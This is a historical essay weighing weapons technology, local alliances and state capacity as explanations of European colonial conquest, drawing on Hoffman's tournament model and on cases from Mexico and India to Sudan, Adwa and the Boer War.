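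MacDonald tested the theory on British expansion in India (1798–1805), South Africa (1842–54) and Nigeria (1884–97), using British archives and comparing states or chiefdoms within each region. In India, the decline of the Mughal empire had left many rulers competing for power. After the ruler of the northern state of Awadh died in 1797, for example, members of his family sought British help against each other. Migrations had produced similar divisions in southern Africa. In both places the British could choose among potential allies. They had few earlier ties in the Niger Delta but still won because its peoples were divided.

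The reviewer Peter Liberman points out that the Delta suggests divisions among the defenders matter more than ties to the invader. Mexico supports his point. MacDonald's theory is about the nineteenth century, but if we apply it to Cortés, the half about ties to the invader fails, because nobody in central Mexico had dealt with a Spaniard before. Cortés formed his alliances during the invasion. Some began with a battle, and Tlaxcala's rulers then offered their daughters in marriage to strengthen their alliance, according to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*.

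### The reviewers' objections

Adria Lawrence makes a similar point using MacDonald's own cases. In South Africa and Nigeria, the British seem to have formed some alliances during the conquest. She adds that an invasion can destroy trust built up in peacetime, as happened when France began encroaching on Morocco. She also argues that invaders can create the divisions they exploit. In 1904 the French insisted that the sultan give in to a kidnapper who wanted control of Tangier, and they later argued that Morocco had become ungovernable and needed their protection.

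MacDonald replies that most collaborators in his cases had known the invaders long before anyone planned a conquest. They were also useful as go-betweens because they could persuade others to stay neutral or surrender. Long acquaintance is a plausible explanation for India, where the Company had traded for two centuries, but not for Mexico or Peru.

Michael Neiberg, a military historian, objects that the book replaces one single-cause explanation with another. His counterexamples are the Opium Wars, which Britain won mainly through better technology and organization despite having few local ties in China, and the American Revolutionary War, which it lost despite its many ties to loyalists and Indian nations.

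MacDonald says he meant that ties were the most important cause, not the only one. On China, he points to the Qing's internal troubles and to officials in the treaty ports who had an interest in compromise. This doesn't help much with the first war, which was over before the rebellion he stresses most, the Taiping, started in 1850. On America, he replies that General Burgoyne's army lost at Saratoga in 1777 partly because the loyalists Burgoyne expected never came and his Native American auxiliaries left. That is a fair account of the campaign, but it is a weak defence of the theory because if ties count only when the allies turn up and fight, we can't use them to predict which invasions will succeed.

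Liberman's most serious objection is that nearly half of all conquests outside the world's core since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, just after modern rifles had given Western armies a large lead. It is hard to think of a change in social ties that happened worldwide in the same two decades. MacDonald's published reply does not address this objection.

Headrick and MacDonald can both be right because they are comparing different things. The British armies MacDonald studied were all fairly well armed, so weapons could not explain much of the difference between their campaigns. But divisions among local elites cannot explain why conquest suddenly became so much more common, because those divisions existed in 1800 as well as in 1890.

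### Europeans before 1800

The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further than MacDonald for the period before industrial weapons. He disputes the "military revolution" thesis that constant war at home gave European states the guns, drilled infantry, new fortifications and strong governments that they used to conquer other continents. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions overseas largely lacked these things. European states fought each other with tens of thousands of men but usually sent only hundreds abroad, often under private adventurers.

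Many of the peoples Europeans met in Asia already had guns too, and some Asian armies were far larger than any in Europe. Philobiblon's *Notes from Empires of the Weak*, a reader's notes on Sharman's 2019 book, summarizes the book's main claim that between 1500 and 1750, Europeans could not defeat even middling powers unless disease gave them a major advantage. The Portuguese invaded Kandy, a mountain kingdom in Ceylon, in 1594, 1630 and 1638. Its soldiers had bows and spears, but they ambushed the invaders in the forests and killed the Portuguese commander each time. Spain and Portugal also spent far more on failed wars in North Africa than they ever spent in the Americas.

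Sharman thinks Europeans expanded mostly by finding local partners and deferring to strong rulers, who let them trade from the coast. Many of these rulers cared little about controlling the sea, so the two sides had less to fight over. A review of his book *Empires of the Weak* quotes him calling expansion "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination".

This is a good description of most of Asia and Africa before the middle of the eighteenth century, but it fits the Americas less well. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* reports that Sharman credits the Spanish victories there to alliances and disease rather than better weapons. That seems too strong, given what Spanish cavalry did at Otumba and Lima. Europeans could lack any general superiority and still have a large advantage over opponents who had neither steel nor horses. Sharman's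 argument is also compatible with Headrick's, since Sharman accepts that the Industrial Revolution was vital to how Europeans built their later empires.

### Whether the weapons attracted the allies

People who think weapons mattered most can accept nearly everything above and still ask why local leaders wanted the invaders as allies. Tlaxcala had tens of thousands of soldiers, so a few hundred foreigners with ordinary weapons would have had little to offer it. Perhaps local leaders joined the invaders because European weapons made an invader victory look likely.

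Mexico provides good evidence for this. Tlaxcala made peace only after losing many warriors. Cortés's letter in Fitch (2004), *Cortes meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala chief*, says that when Tlaxcala's captain general came to submit, he told Cortés that his people had already tried their full strength against him by day and night. According to Memórica, a Mexican government history site, Cortés defeated the defenders of Izúcar, a town south-east of the Valley of Mexico, in 1520, and all the nearby towns then came to offer their friendship. The allies could also change their minds. Restall writes that tens of thousands of them went home after Cortés's defeat on 30 June 1521. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating into the last part of the city.

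But Tlaxcala's most important decision came in the summer of 1520, when the Spaniards seemed to be losing. They had just fled Tenochtitlan, and many Tlaxcalans had died with them. Mexica ambassadors arrived to propose an alliance against the survivors. According to Noticonquista (2020), Xicotencatl the Younger wanted to accept and kill the Spaniards, but Maxixcatzin called him a coward and a traitor and shoved him down some steps. The ambassadors went home without a deal. Leaders who only wanted to join the likely winner would probably have accepted the Mexica offer. Maxixcatzin may have thought the Spaniards could still win, but accepting also meant trusting the empire that had been trying to subdue Tlaxcala for decades.

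So the weapons seem to have made the Spaniards worth having as allies, while old hatreds did more to keep the alliance together when the war went badly. This makes it harder to compare the two causes with Northcott's formula, which removes one cause and holds everything else fixed. If Cortés had come without steel or horses, Tlaxcala would probably have killed him or ignored him in September 1519. Taking away his weapons therefore takes away most of his allies too, so a calculation that leaves him those allies understates the effect of the weapons. By contrast, if the Mexica and their neighbours had been at peace, Cortés would still have had his swords and horses, but only a few hundred men to use them.

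## The case for state capacity: money, supply and organisation behind the weapons

Lobengula's thousand modern rifles did him little good without enough cartridges or practice. Historians who put state capacity first think money and organisation were the main difference between the two sides in wars like his. Before a soldier could fire a Maxim, somebody had to pay for its development, build a factory, raise a tax or a loan to buy the gun, and carry tonnes of cartridges to the army. Without this support, an invader's Maxims would soon have been of as little use as Lobengula's rifles.

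*Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* gives the most carefully worked-out version of this case. Philip Hoffman asks why Europeans had the better weapons, given that guns came from China, Chinese soldiers were firing in volleys about two centuries before European ones, and the Ottomans made excellent artillery in the early sixteenth century. Yet by the late seventeenth century, China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had all fallen behind western Europe. Hoffman thinks the usual explanation, constant war between Europe's rival states, can't be enough, because eighteenth-century India also had rival states constantly at war but got most of its new weapons and tactics from Europe.

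### Hoffman's tournament model

Hoffman treats war between two rulers as a tournament, in which contestants make enormous efforts for a prize that only the winner gets. The prize, P, might be territory, a trade monopoly or glory. Each ruler chooses a military effort, z₁ or z₂, which is the value of the soldiers, ships and supplies he mobilizes. Each unit of effort has a political cost, c₁ or c₂, so a tax that sets off a revolt has a high cost however much silver it brings in. Ruler 1's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, z₁/(z₁ + z₂).

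Ruler 1 therefore chooses z₁ to make his expected winnings, minus his costs, as large as possible:

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁

More effort always improves his chances, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. He stops when one more unit would add exactly as much to his expected winnings as it costs. Ruler 2 does the same, which gives two equations:

P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

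Adding them together gives P/(z₁ + z₂) = c₁ + c₂. The total effort is therefore

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Dividing one equation by the other shows that z₁/z₂ = c₂/c₁, so a ruler whose costs are half his rival's makes twice the effort.

Suppose the prize is worth 9, and each unit of effort costs 1 for ruler 1 and 2 for ruler 2. Total effort is 9/(1 + 2) = 3 units, of which ruler 1 supplies 2 and ruler 2 supplies 1. Ruler 1 has a two-thirds chance of winning. His expected winnings are 6 and his effort costs 2, so his expected net gain is 4. Ruler 2's expected winnings are 3 and his effort also costs 2, so his expected net gain is 1.

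Both rulers must also pay a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system before any fighting starts. If this cost is 0.5, ruler 2 still finds the war worthwhile. If it were more than 1, he would stay out, ruler 1 would take the prize unopposed, and neither would spend anything on fighting.

The last step links spending to better weapons. According to Hoffman, most military improvements before 1800 came from use, as armies tried things, kept what worked and copied whoever had beaten them. He compares this to drawing straws, where each unit of effort gives one draw and the longest straw is the best innovation of the war. If a straw is equally likely to represent any improvement from zero to 40 percent, one draw gives an average improvement of 20 percent, and the best of three draws gives an average of 30 percent.

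With the same prize and fixed cost, three invented pairs of rulers get very different results:

| Cost per unit of effort | Weaker ruler's expected gain, before the fixed cost | Total effort | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 and 5 | 0.25, so he stays out | 0 | None |

The rulers in the second row are just as willing to fight as those in the first, but they spend a third as much and learn less from it. This is why constant war isn't enough in Hoffman's account. A single war makes only a modest difference, but the next pair of rulers can start from the best innovation of the last war, so a region that keeps spending heavily can build a large lead over several centuries.

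### What the model predicts for Europe, China and India

Hoffman concludes that gunpowder weapons would keep improving only where four conditions held together:

1. Rulers fought often.
2. They spent heavily on their wars.
3. They relied mainly on gunpowder weapons, which were new enough to have a lot of room for improvement.
4. They could easily adopt one another's innovations.

Western Europe met all four conditions. Its main powers were at war for 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, and they hired one another's gunsmiths and engineers even when their rulers objected. The results showed in both firing rates and prices. In 1600 the average French infantryman, counting the many who carried pikes, fired about one successful shot every five minutes. By 1750 he fired two a minute. In England, the price of a pistol relative to a spade fell to a sixth of its earlier level between the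 mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries.

China fought about as often, but mostly against nomads. It was at war with foreigners in 56 percent of the years between 1500 and 1799, but in only 3 percent if we leave out wars against nomads. Mounted archers were usually more useful in those wars than guns, which were hard to supply on the steppe. China was also so much larger than its neighbours that few of them wanted to fight it, like the weaker ruler in the last row of the table. Its taxes were low too, at about 8 grams of silver per person in 1776, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England. The model therefore predicts that China would improve its guns in bursts, when it had enemies who also used them, and then fall behind. This is roughly what happened. China caught up in several areas during the wars of the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but it never switched from matchlock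 muskets, which were fired with a smouldering cord, to the more reliable flintlocks.

India met every condition except heavy spending. The states that replaced the Mughal empire fought constantly with guns and bought the latest European ones, but local elites kept much of the tax money. Mysore, a southern kingdom that later had perhaps the best tax system in the region, still had no regular tax revenue in 1725. Its ruler Tipu Sultan later tried to replace the local collectors, but his new men didn't know what the land was worth.

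Indian rulers also had to worry about relatives who wanted their thrones, which made victory less valuable to them. The East India Company had no royal family to fight over the succession. If a ruler has a probability d of surviving such a dispute, victory is worth only d × P to him, and the odds against him become c₂/(d × c₁) when his opponent has no such problem. If his costs are twice his opponent's, the odds against him are 2 to 1 when his throne is secure and 4 to 1 when he has an even chance of keeping it.

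Nobody can observe political costs directly, which weakens this argument. Hoffman infers them partly from low wartime taxes, so he risks explaining low spending by high political costs and then using the low spending as evidence of those costs. For India, he has independent evidence from struggles over tax collection, but no good figures for total revenue. Japan provides a cleaner test because conditions changed within one country. Its warlords made rapid progress with guns during the sixteenth-century civil wars, but this stopped once the Tokugawa shoguns had unified the country and ended the fighting.

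European weapons improved faster after 1815, even though wars within Europe became much rarer and the original model seems to predict that improvement would then stop. Hoffman's explanation is that the great powers kept arming while they negotiated, and that engineers could now test ideas without a war. When France added steam warships in the 1840s, Britain joined the race. In 1845 it settled an argument over propellers and paddle wheels partly by holding a tug-of-war between two ships. Real military spending by the European great powers rose more than fivefold between 1816 and 1913. Zulu and Ndebele armies therefore faced weapons that European powers had developed mainly to intimidate one another.

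### The Marathas and the Sikhs

The best way to separate the effect of state capacity from that of weapons is to look at wars in which both sides had similar weapons. Britain fought several in India. European officers had drilled battalions of infantry for Daulat Rao Scindia, one of the leading Maratha rulers, and his foundries made good artillery. At Assaye in September 1803, about 11,000 of these infantrymen, with over 100 guns and a mass of cavalry, faced Arthur Wellesley, later the Duke of Wellington. Wellesley won, but he lost nearly 1,600 of his roughly 9,500 men. At Omdurman, Kitchener had an army almost three times the size and lost fewer than a third as many men.

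Scindia struggled to pay for all this. In 1798 he had been so short of money for his troops that he let his father-in-law extort it from the wealthy residents of Pune, the Maratha capital. The Company could borrow from people like these because it could repay them from the taxes of Bengal. When war came in 1803, the Company offered pensions to British officers who left Scindia's service, and many accepted. His battalions fought at Laswari that November without most of their European officers and still inflicted heavy losses. The British commander, Gerard Lake, wrote afterwards that the result would have been very doubtful if French officers had still been leading them.

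Historians who stress local allies also cite this war as evidence, since bribery and arranged defections did so much to decide it. But a bribe or a pension works only if the recipient expects to be paid, so the Company's good credit helped it win people over. Even the Company could borrow only so much, though. The cost of the wars alarmed its directors in London, and the governor-general who had started them, Wellesley's brother Richard, lost his post in 1805.

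The Sikh kingdom in the Punjab had an even better army. Its ruler Ranjit Singh had hired veterans of Napoleon's wars to train his infantry and gunners. But he died in 1839, and three of his successors were dead within five years. The army nearly doubled in size, and its regiments elected committees to demand higher pay, which the treasury could not reliably provide. A sepoy, an Indian soldier in the Company's army, earned less than a Sikh infantryman but could usually count on being paid.

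The British nearly lost the first Sikh war at Ferozeshah in December 1845. They had about 2,400 men killed or wounded in two days, and their guns had almost run out of ammunition when a fresh Sikh army arrived. Its commander, Tej Singh, withdrew after some shelling. Many historians suspect he wanted to lose, because the Sikh court had come to fear its own soldiers more than it feared the British.

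The Company won the war in February 1846 and demanded 15 million rupees. The Sikh government could pay only a third, so it gave up territory including Kashmir, which the Company promptly sold to another ruler for 7.5 million. The Sikhs also had to hand over guns and shrink their army. When they fought again in 1848–49, they inflicted about 2,400 more casualties at Chillianwala. Five weeks later, at Gujrat, the Company had nearly 100 guns to the Sikhs' 60 or so and won easily. It annexed the Punjab in March 1849.

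A large technology gap can't explain these results, because there wasn't one. The Company did have more guns by Gujrat, but largely because it could replace those it lost and the Sikhs could not. Pay and credit explain a lot, although treachery may have saved the British at Ferozeshah. If Tej Singh had attacked, the Company would probably have lost an army there, but it could have raised another with the taxes of most of India. The Sikhs would have found this much harder after a defeat of the same size, so the Company could survive worse luck.

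### Kitchener's railway

Sudan is harder to interpret because Kitchener had both better weapons and a richer state behind him. But an earlier expedition there had modern weapons without good supply. In 1883 William Hicks, a retired British officer, led an Egyptian army of about 10,000 people, including camp followers, into the dry country south-west of Khartoum. They had breech-loading rifles, German artillery and a few hand-cranked machine guns, but not enough water. The Mahdists surrounded them and killed all but a few hundred. Thirst was not the only cause of the defeat, since many of Hicks's soldiers were unwilling conscripts, but their weapons did not make up for the lack of water.

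Kitchener spent most of his war building. The Nile makes a huge bend between Wadi Halfa, on the Egyptian frontier, and Abu Hamed, with rapids that stopped boats for much of the year. Kitchener ran a railway straight across the desert between the two towns, about 230 miles. Work began on 1 January 1897, and by May only 40 miles of track were in place. The builders laid the other 190 miles in less than six months and reached Abu Hamed on 31 October. A column marching along the river had captured the town for them in August. A train could make the journey from Wadi Halfa in one day, compared with 18 days by camel and steamer.

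The line then followed the Nile south and reached the Atbara river, about 385 miles from Wadi Halfa, in early July 1898, two months before the battle of Omdurman. Trains brought up food, ammunition, British troops and three new gunboats in sections, which workers assembled above the worst of the rapids. Kitchener could now keep 25,800 men in the field hundreds of miles from Egypt, in a country that could not have fed them.

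Churchill's accounts for the campaigns of 1896–98 show how much of the effort went into supply.

| Item | Cost in Egyptian pounds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1,181,372 | 50% |
| Military expenses | 996,223 | 42% |
| Gunboats | 154,934 | 7% |
| Telegraphs | 21,825 | 1% |
| Total | 2,354,354 | 100% |

An Egyptian pound was worth slightly more than a British one. The railway figure includes a separate line along the river, so the desert railway cost somewhat less. Egypt could not easily pay for it all, and the British government lent it about £800,000 and later turned the loan into a gift, while the Khalifa had no comparable lender.

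Kitchener needed both the railway and modern firearms to win at Omdurman in 1898, so Churchill went a little too far when he concluded that "the Khalifa was conquered on the railway." Without the railway, Kitchener could not have brought such a large and well-supplied army there that year, and perhaps not for years afterwards. By Northcott's measure, the railway and the firearms both get full credit. A railway is also a technology, so Headrick could count it on his side of the argument. It adds to the case for state capacity because it took most of two years and half the war's budget before the battle.

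### Companies and private adventurers

Private ventures and companies carried out many of these conquests. Cortés and Pizarro led expeditions funded by investors, and their soldiers took shares of the loot. The East India Company conquered most of India, and Rhodes's company took Matabeleland. If a few hundred privately funded adventurers could topple an empire, and their government contributed little more than a licence, it seems strange to credit that government's fiscal strength.

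*Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* argues that private conquerors used weapons and skills that European rulers had already paid to develop. In 1609 the Dutch East India Company, one of the largest private ventures in the world, spent 420,000 guilders on its forces in Asia. The Dutch government spent about 7 million guilders on its military that year, even though it had just signed a truce. In the 1630s, at war again, it was spending about 20 million a year. If companies alone had paid for wars, Hoffman argues, Europeans would never have built their lead.

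Private individuals could easily obtain the weapons and veterans this spending produced. In early seventeenth-century London or Paris, an unskilled labourer could buy a matchlock musket with two or three weeks' wages. Hoffman calculates that if Pizarro's 167 men at Cajamarca had been picked at random from the population of western Europe, there would have been a better than 99 percent chance that at least one had been to war. The same assumptions give an average of five or six veterans. Pizarro had many more than that, since over half his men had probably fought Native Americans before.

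Hoffman's reply works well for the Dutch and British companies, whose warships, fortresses and drilled infantry came directly out of Europe's wars. It is less convincing for Mexico and Peru, where the Spaniards' most important advantages were steel and horses. Armies across Europe and Asia had used both for centuries before the tournament he describes. Hoffman counts swords and lances as part of "gunpowder technology" because European armies used them alongside guns, but Cortés would have needed them just as much if his king had never spent anything on artillery. Cortés's brigantines and their cannon fit Hoffman's argument better.

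The private ventures also show that a capable state was not enough for overseas conquest. The Qing government could supply armies far out on the steppe, and by the mid-eighteenth century it had destroyed the nomads who had long threatened China. But it had little reason to conquer anyone overseas, and Chinese governments often restricted foreign trade and private gun ownership, which made it hard for private adventurers to attempt such conquests themselves. One exception was Koxinga, a Chinese commander from a family of smugglers and pirates, who drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662. European rulers generally encouraged such adventurers, partly because rulers could not supervise a war from months away and partly because the adventurers bore much of the risk.

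By the nineteenth century little separated company from state. The East India Company that fought the Sikhs collected taxes, ran courts and answered to the British government. Rhodes's company was closer to a private venture, and the Maxims it took to Bulawayo came from a private inventor with private investors. But Maxim's main customers were governments, and without them he would have had little reason to build a factory. When the Ndebele rose in 1896, the company could not defeat them with its own men and had to call in British troops.

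## When better-armed armies lost, and how the gap closed

Most of the evidence for all four explanations comes from wars the invaders won. The wars they lost help test these explanations. If an explanation is right, invaders who lost should usually have lacked the advantage it credits for the victories. In three of the worst defeats, at Isandlwana, in Sudan and at Adwa, the losing army had breech-loading rifles and artillery.

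### Isandlwana and the Hicks expedition

About 20,000 Zulu attacked the British camp at Isandlwana on 22 January 1879. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left before dawn with more than half his men to look for the Zulu army, but he was looking in the wrong place. The roughly 1,700 who stayed behind had Martini-Henry rifles and two field guns, but they hadn't dug trenches or drawn their wagons into a ring. They formed a long, thin line, and the Zulu got around both ends. More than 1,300 of the defenders died, along with at least 1,000 Zulu.

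That evening, 3,000 to 4,000 Zulu attacked a mission station at Rorke's Drift, about ten miles away. Some 150 men with the same rifles held it all night behind walls of biscuit boxes and maize sacks, and 17 of them died. The attackers outnumbered them by more than twenty to one, compared with about twelve to one at Isandlwana. These Zulu were tired and hungry, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a breech-loader was far more effective when the enemy could not easily reach or surround the men firing it.

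Britain lost at Isandlwana despite having plenty of local allies and state capacity. Several hundred of the men in the camp were African auxiliaries, and the British government was one of the richest in the world. Its wealth could not save the camp, but it let Britain ship in thousands of reinforcements and invade again within months, while the Zulu could not replace their dead.

Hicks's army lost in Sudan in 1883 partly because it lacked water and willing soldiers. The Mahdists had also captured thousands of rifles when they took the town of El Obeid that January. Their riflemen, many of them former government soldiers, shot at Hicks's column from cover for days before the final attack. Egypt was deep in debt, and Britain, which had occupied Egypt in 1882, made it give up Sudan rather than send another army. Egypt did not get Sudan back until Kitchener's campaign, whereas Britain recovered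 from Isandlwana in less than six months.

### How Menelik got his rifles

At Adwa in 1896, the Italians faced an army with rifles about as good as their own. McLachlan's *Armies of the Adowa Campaign 1896* reprints an 1887 estimate that Ethiopia had 145,000 fighting men, of whom 71,000 had firearms and only 28,000 had breech-loaders. McLachlan thinks Menelik's army may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loaders by 1896. History of War's *Battle of Adwa, 1-2 March 1896* gives a lower figure of just over 70,000 modern rifles, but even that would be about two and a half times the number of breech-loaders in the 1887 estimate.

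Italy supplied many of these guns itself. In the 1880s Menelik, then king of Shewa in central Ethiopia, got weapons from Italy in return for staying neutral in its conflict with the emperor Yohannes. *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (Caulk, 1972) cites an incomplete Italian count of the guns Italy had helped Menelik acquire: over 14,000 muzzle-loaders, about as many Remington breech-loaders and 5,800 Italian Vetterlis.

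After Yohannes died in 1889, Menelik became emperor and signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Italian text gave Italy control of Ethiopia's foreign relations, but the Amharic text only let Menelik use Italy as a go-between if he wished. He protested when he found out, but did not renounce the treaty until 1893. *The Battle of Adwa*, a London Review of Books essay reviewing a book by the historian Raymond Jonas, suggests he was waiting for Italy to deliver the rest of his weapons. An Ethiopian poem of the time calls Europeans fools for giving away an instrument of death they had made.

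Menelik had other suppliers by then. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* lists Russia, France, Germany and Britain as well as Italy, and says he exploited their rivalries over north-east Africa. France and Russia did not recognize Italy's claim to a protectorate. In 1895 they sent him modern rifles and artillery through the French port of Djibouti, according to the South African Military History Society. A government that refused to sell him arms would mostly have given a rival the sale and some influence over Ethiopia.

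Menelik bought from many suppliers, so his army had a mix of rifles. Remingtons were probably the most common, but his soldiers also carried British Martini-Henrys, French Gras rifles, Russian Berdans and some Lebels, the French magazine rifles that used the most advanced ammunition in the world. Many needed different cartridges, and each man generally had to find his own ammunition. History of War puts the total supply for the battle at 5 million rounds, or about 70 per rifle, even fewer than Lobengula had received.

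Menelik's men managed with so few because they already knew how to shoot. Many had fought in Ethiopia's civil wars or in his conquests to the south, and cartridges were so valuable that people used them as money. The British traveller Augustus Wylde, quoted by McLachlan, thought they were good shots at up to 400–600 yards and said they "never shoot in a hurry". They fought in loose groups and bunched together only for the final charge, which suited modern rifles better than a massed advance like the Khalifa's. Caulk stresses that Menelik did all this without creating a European-style army, so a state could use European weapons effectively without copying European drill.

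Italy did not use the best weapons it had. Some of its reinforcements received old Remingtons instead of the new 1891 magazine rifle, partly to use up old cartridges. The Italians also made little use of machine guns against Ethiopia. In 1887 they took two to Dogali, near the coast, where both soon jammed and an Ethiopian force killed 430 Italians. McLachlan can't tell whether they had any at Adwa, but is sure none played a significant part. Menelik had several automatic cannon, which outranged the Italian artillery.

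### The battle of Adwa

Menelik called up his army in September 1895. Some contingents walked for 150 days to reach the north, through regions where drought and cattle plague had left little food, so he set up depots along the way. In December his vanguard destroyed an Italian force of about 1,800 men at Amba Alagi. The vanguard then besieged the fort at Mekele, where the garrison sent up an observation balloon to frighten the attackers. The Ethiopians were impressed, but decided it was unimportant because it did them no harm. They cut off the fort's water, and the garrison surrendered in January.

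By late February the main armies were about 16 miles apart near Adwa. Estimates of Menelik's army range from about 73,000 to 120,000 men. The Italian commander, General Oreste Baratieri, had between 14,000 and 19,000, including several thousand African soldiers called ascari, with 56 guns to Menelik's 42. The Italians faced odds between four and eight to one, slightly better than those the Company's column had faced in Matabeleland. They had won against such odds before. In January 1895, at Coatit, 3,883 men on the Italian side, mostly ascari, had beaten 19,000 Ethiopians. Of those Ethiopians, 12,000 had firearms, but between a third and a half of the firearms were muzzle-loaders.

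Both armies were running out of food. Menelik announced on 29 February that he would leave the next day. Baratieri wanted to withdraw too, but his brigade commanders all opposed it, and his government was demanding a victory by telegram. That night he ordered an advance. If he had waited one more day, there might have been no battle at Adwa.

Baratieri planned to occupy a line of hills before dawn and let the Ethiopians attack him there. Three brigades marched by separate paths in the dark, with a fourth in reserve. General Albertone's ascari, on the left, were supposed to stop at a hill that Baratieri's sketch map called Kidane Meret. Albertone reached it and waited about an hour, but his guides told him, correctly, that the real Kidane Meret was some four miles further on. He went on to it, and from about six o'clock a large part of Menelik's army attacked him.

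Baratieri sent General Dabormida's brigade forward to support Albertone. But Dabormida went too far to the right and ended up about three miles north of him, leaving a spur in the centre of the Italian line unguarded. The Ethiopians occupied the spur at about half past ten and broke through. All the Italian brigades were now fighting separately against much larger forces, and by mid-afternoon the survivors were fleeing.

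At Adwa, most estimates put the dead on the Italian side at 5,600 to just over 6,000, although Origins' *when ethiopia stunned world* mentions a report of only about 3,600. Between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died, so the two sides lost roughly equal numbers, whereas at Omdurman about two hundred Mahdists died for each of Kitchener's men killed. The Ethiopians captured between 3,000 and 4,000 prisoners, some 11,000 rifles and all the Italian artillery.

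### What Italy lacked

Mistakes like the one caused by Albertone's map explain why Baratieri lost his army, but avoiding them would not have let him conquer Ethiopia. McLachlan thinks the Italian position would have been strong if Albertone had stopped where Baratieri wanted, because the Ethiopians would have had to charge uphill or through narrow gaps. The Italians might well have survived the day, but they had only two or three days' food left and would still have had to retreat.

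Italy also had few allies among the Ethiopian nobility. It wrote to Menelik's nobles to win them over, but some of them showed him the letters and helped him plan how to trick the Italians. He kept the northern princes loyal partly by not collecting the tribute they owed him. One Italian ally in the north, Ras Sibhat, changed sides about two weeks before the battle. According to a source in Caulk, his son later told an Italian prisoner that earlier Italian withdrawals had made Italy's allies afraid of being abandoned. This fits MacDonald's theory that conquest is hardest where local leaders have strong ties to one another.

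State capacity also favoured Ethiopia more than one would expect. Italy was far richer, but its government was nearly bankrupt and reluctant to pay for the war. Baratieri's men were often on half rations, and their boots fell apart on the rocks. Menelik received more tax revenue than any recent emperor had. Disease doesn't help explain the result, since Ethiopia had suffered far more than Italy from cattle plague and famine.

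In 1868, by contrast, the British general Robert Napier had marched 13,000 soldiers inland to free European hostages and defeated the emperor Tewodros, losing two men. Tewodros had few modern guns and few allies left, and the ruler of the northern province of Tigray helped the British in return for weapons. Both the weapons and the politics had changed by 1896, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Napier also had a much easier task, because he left as soon as he had won. Even so, his expedition cost £9 million, nearly four times as much as Kitchener's campaigns in Sudan.

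In October 1896 Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence and agreed to pay 10 million lire, officially for the upkeep of Italian prisoners. Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea, its colony on the coast. Adwa affected who ruled Ethiopia in the long run, though the London Review of Books calls it "a temporary respite" because Italy invaded again in 1935. That invasion came almost forty years later, and the occupation lasted only five years. By 1935 the technology gap had reopened, and Italy used aircraft, tanks and poison gas to take the capital in seven months.

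### The arms trade and the attempt to stop it

Each time a European army adopted a new rifle, it had hundreds of thousands of old ones to get rid of. Grant argues in *Rulers, guns, and money* that private arms manufacturers could no longer survive on orders from their own governments, so they sold abroad for profit and persuaded those governments that the sales brought prestige. In 1888 the British consul in Zanzibar estimated that 80,000 to 100,000 firearms a year were entering East Africa through that island alone.

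European governments tried to restrict this trade in the Brussels Act of 1890. Most of the act was about suppressing the slave trade, but it also banned private imports of modern rifles and their ammunition across Africa between 20° north and 22° south, with a few exceptions. Colonial governments could still arm their own forces, and dealers could sell flintlock muskets and ordinary gunpowder under licence. Africans could therefore keep buying the guns least dangerous to a colonial army.

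Cutting off arms supplies worked better against some rulers than others. Samori Touré, who built an empire in what is now Guinea and its neighbours, had bought several thousand modern rifles, many of them through the British colony of Sierra Leone. The British cut off this supply in the early 1890s. Samori's blacksmiths could copy a French repeating rifle by hand, but by the usual estimate they made only about 12 guns a week and 200–300 cartridges a day. At that rate, an army with 6,000 of these rifles would get one new cartridge per rifle every 20–30 days. Samori held out until the French captured him in 1898.

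The act did much less to stop Menelik from buying arms, because France controlled Djibouti and had no wish to help Italy take Ethiopia. An arms embargo works only if everyone who can supply the buyer cooperates, and Ethiopia's suppliers were rivals.

### Japan buys weapons, then builds them

Menelik never became independent of his suppliers. Caulk mentions only a cartridge factory and a new powder mill. Japan went much further, partly because it started with a large population, skilled metalworkers and a government that could collect taxes nationwide.

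In 1863 and 1864, Western warships bombarded the ports of two Japanese domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, whose forces had attacked foreigners. Both domains then bought Western arms. In 1865 Chōshū bought about 7,300 rifles and muskets through Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki. Three years later an alliance led by the two domains overthrew the shogun's government. The new rulers introduced conscription and a land tax paid in cash, and hired foreign engineers for their arsenals. In 1880 the army adopted the Murata, a single-shot breech-loader that a Japanese officer had designed by borrowing from European models. A repeating version followed in 1889.

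Japan took about 15 years to go from buying foreign rifles to making its own design, and about 40 to do the same with battleships. It began its war against Russia in 1904 with six battleships, all built in British yards, and didn't launch a large battleship of its own until 1906. But it didn't need to build everything itself to win, as long as Britain would sell to it.

China had been buying modern weapons too. When it fought Japan in 1894–95, it had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese fleet, but it lost badly. Its ships were short of good shells, its soldiers had many different kinds of rifle, and most of its regional fleets stayed out of the war. Japan's better organization mattered more than China's best ships, which supports the case for state capacity.

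### When both sides had the new weapons

Britain fought opponents with modern rifles in the South African War of 1899–1902. The Transvaal, one of the two Boer republics, had grown rich from gold and bought about 37,000 German Mauser magazine rifles, along with French and German artillery and some Maxims. At Colenso in December 1899, fifteen months after the Khalifa's army had attacked across open ground at Omdurman, British troops made the same kind of attack against Boers in concealed trenches. The British had about 1,100 men killed, wounded or captured, and the Boers had about 40 casualties.

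Britain won the war by sending far more men. About 450,000 soldiers served on its side, against fewer than 90,000 Boers. Britain had taken both Boer capitals by June 1900, but thousands of Boers went on fighting as mounted guerrillas for almost two more years. Kitchener, now in command, had his troops burn about 30,000 farmhouses and put civilians in camps, where about 28,000 Boers and probably at least 20,000 black Africans died. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, finds that three quarters of states in colonial wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states, and that they did so more often when their opponents used guerrilla tactics.

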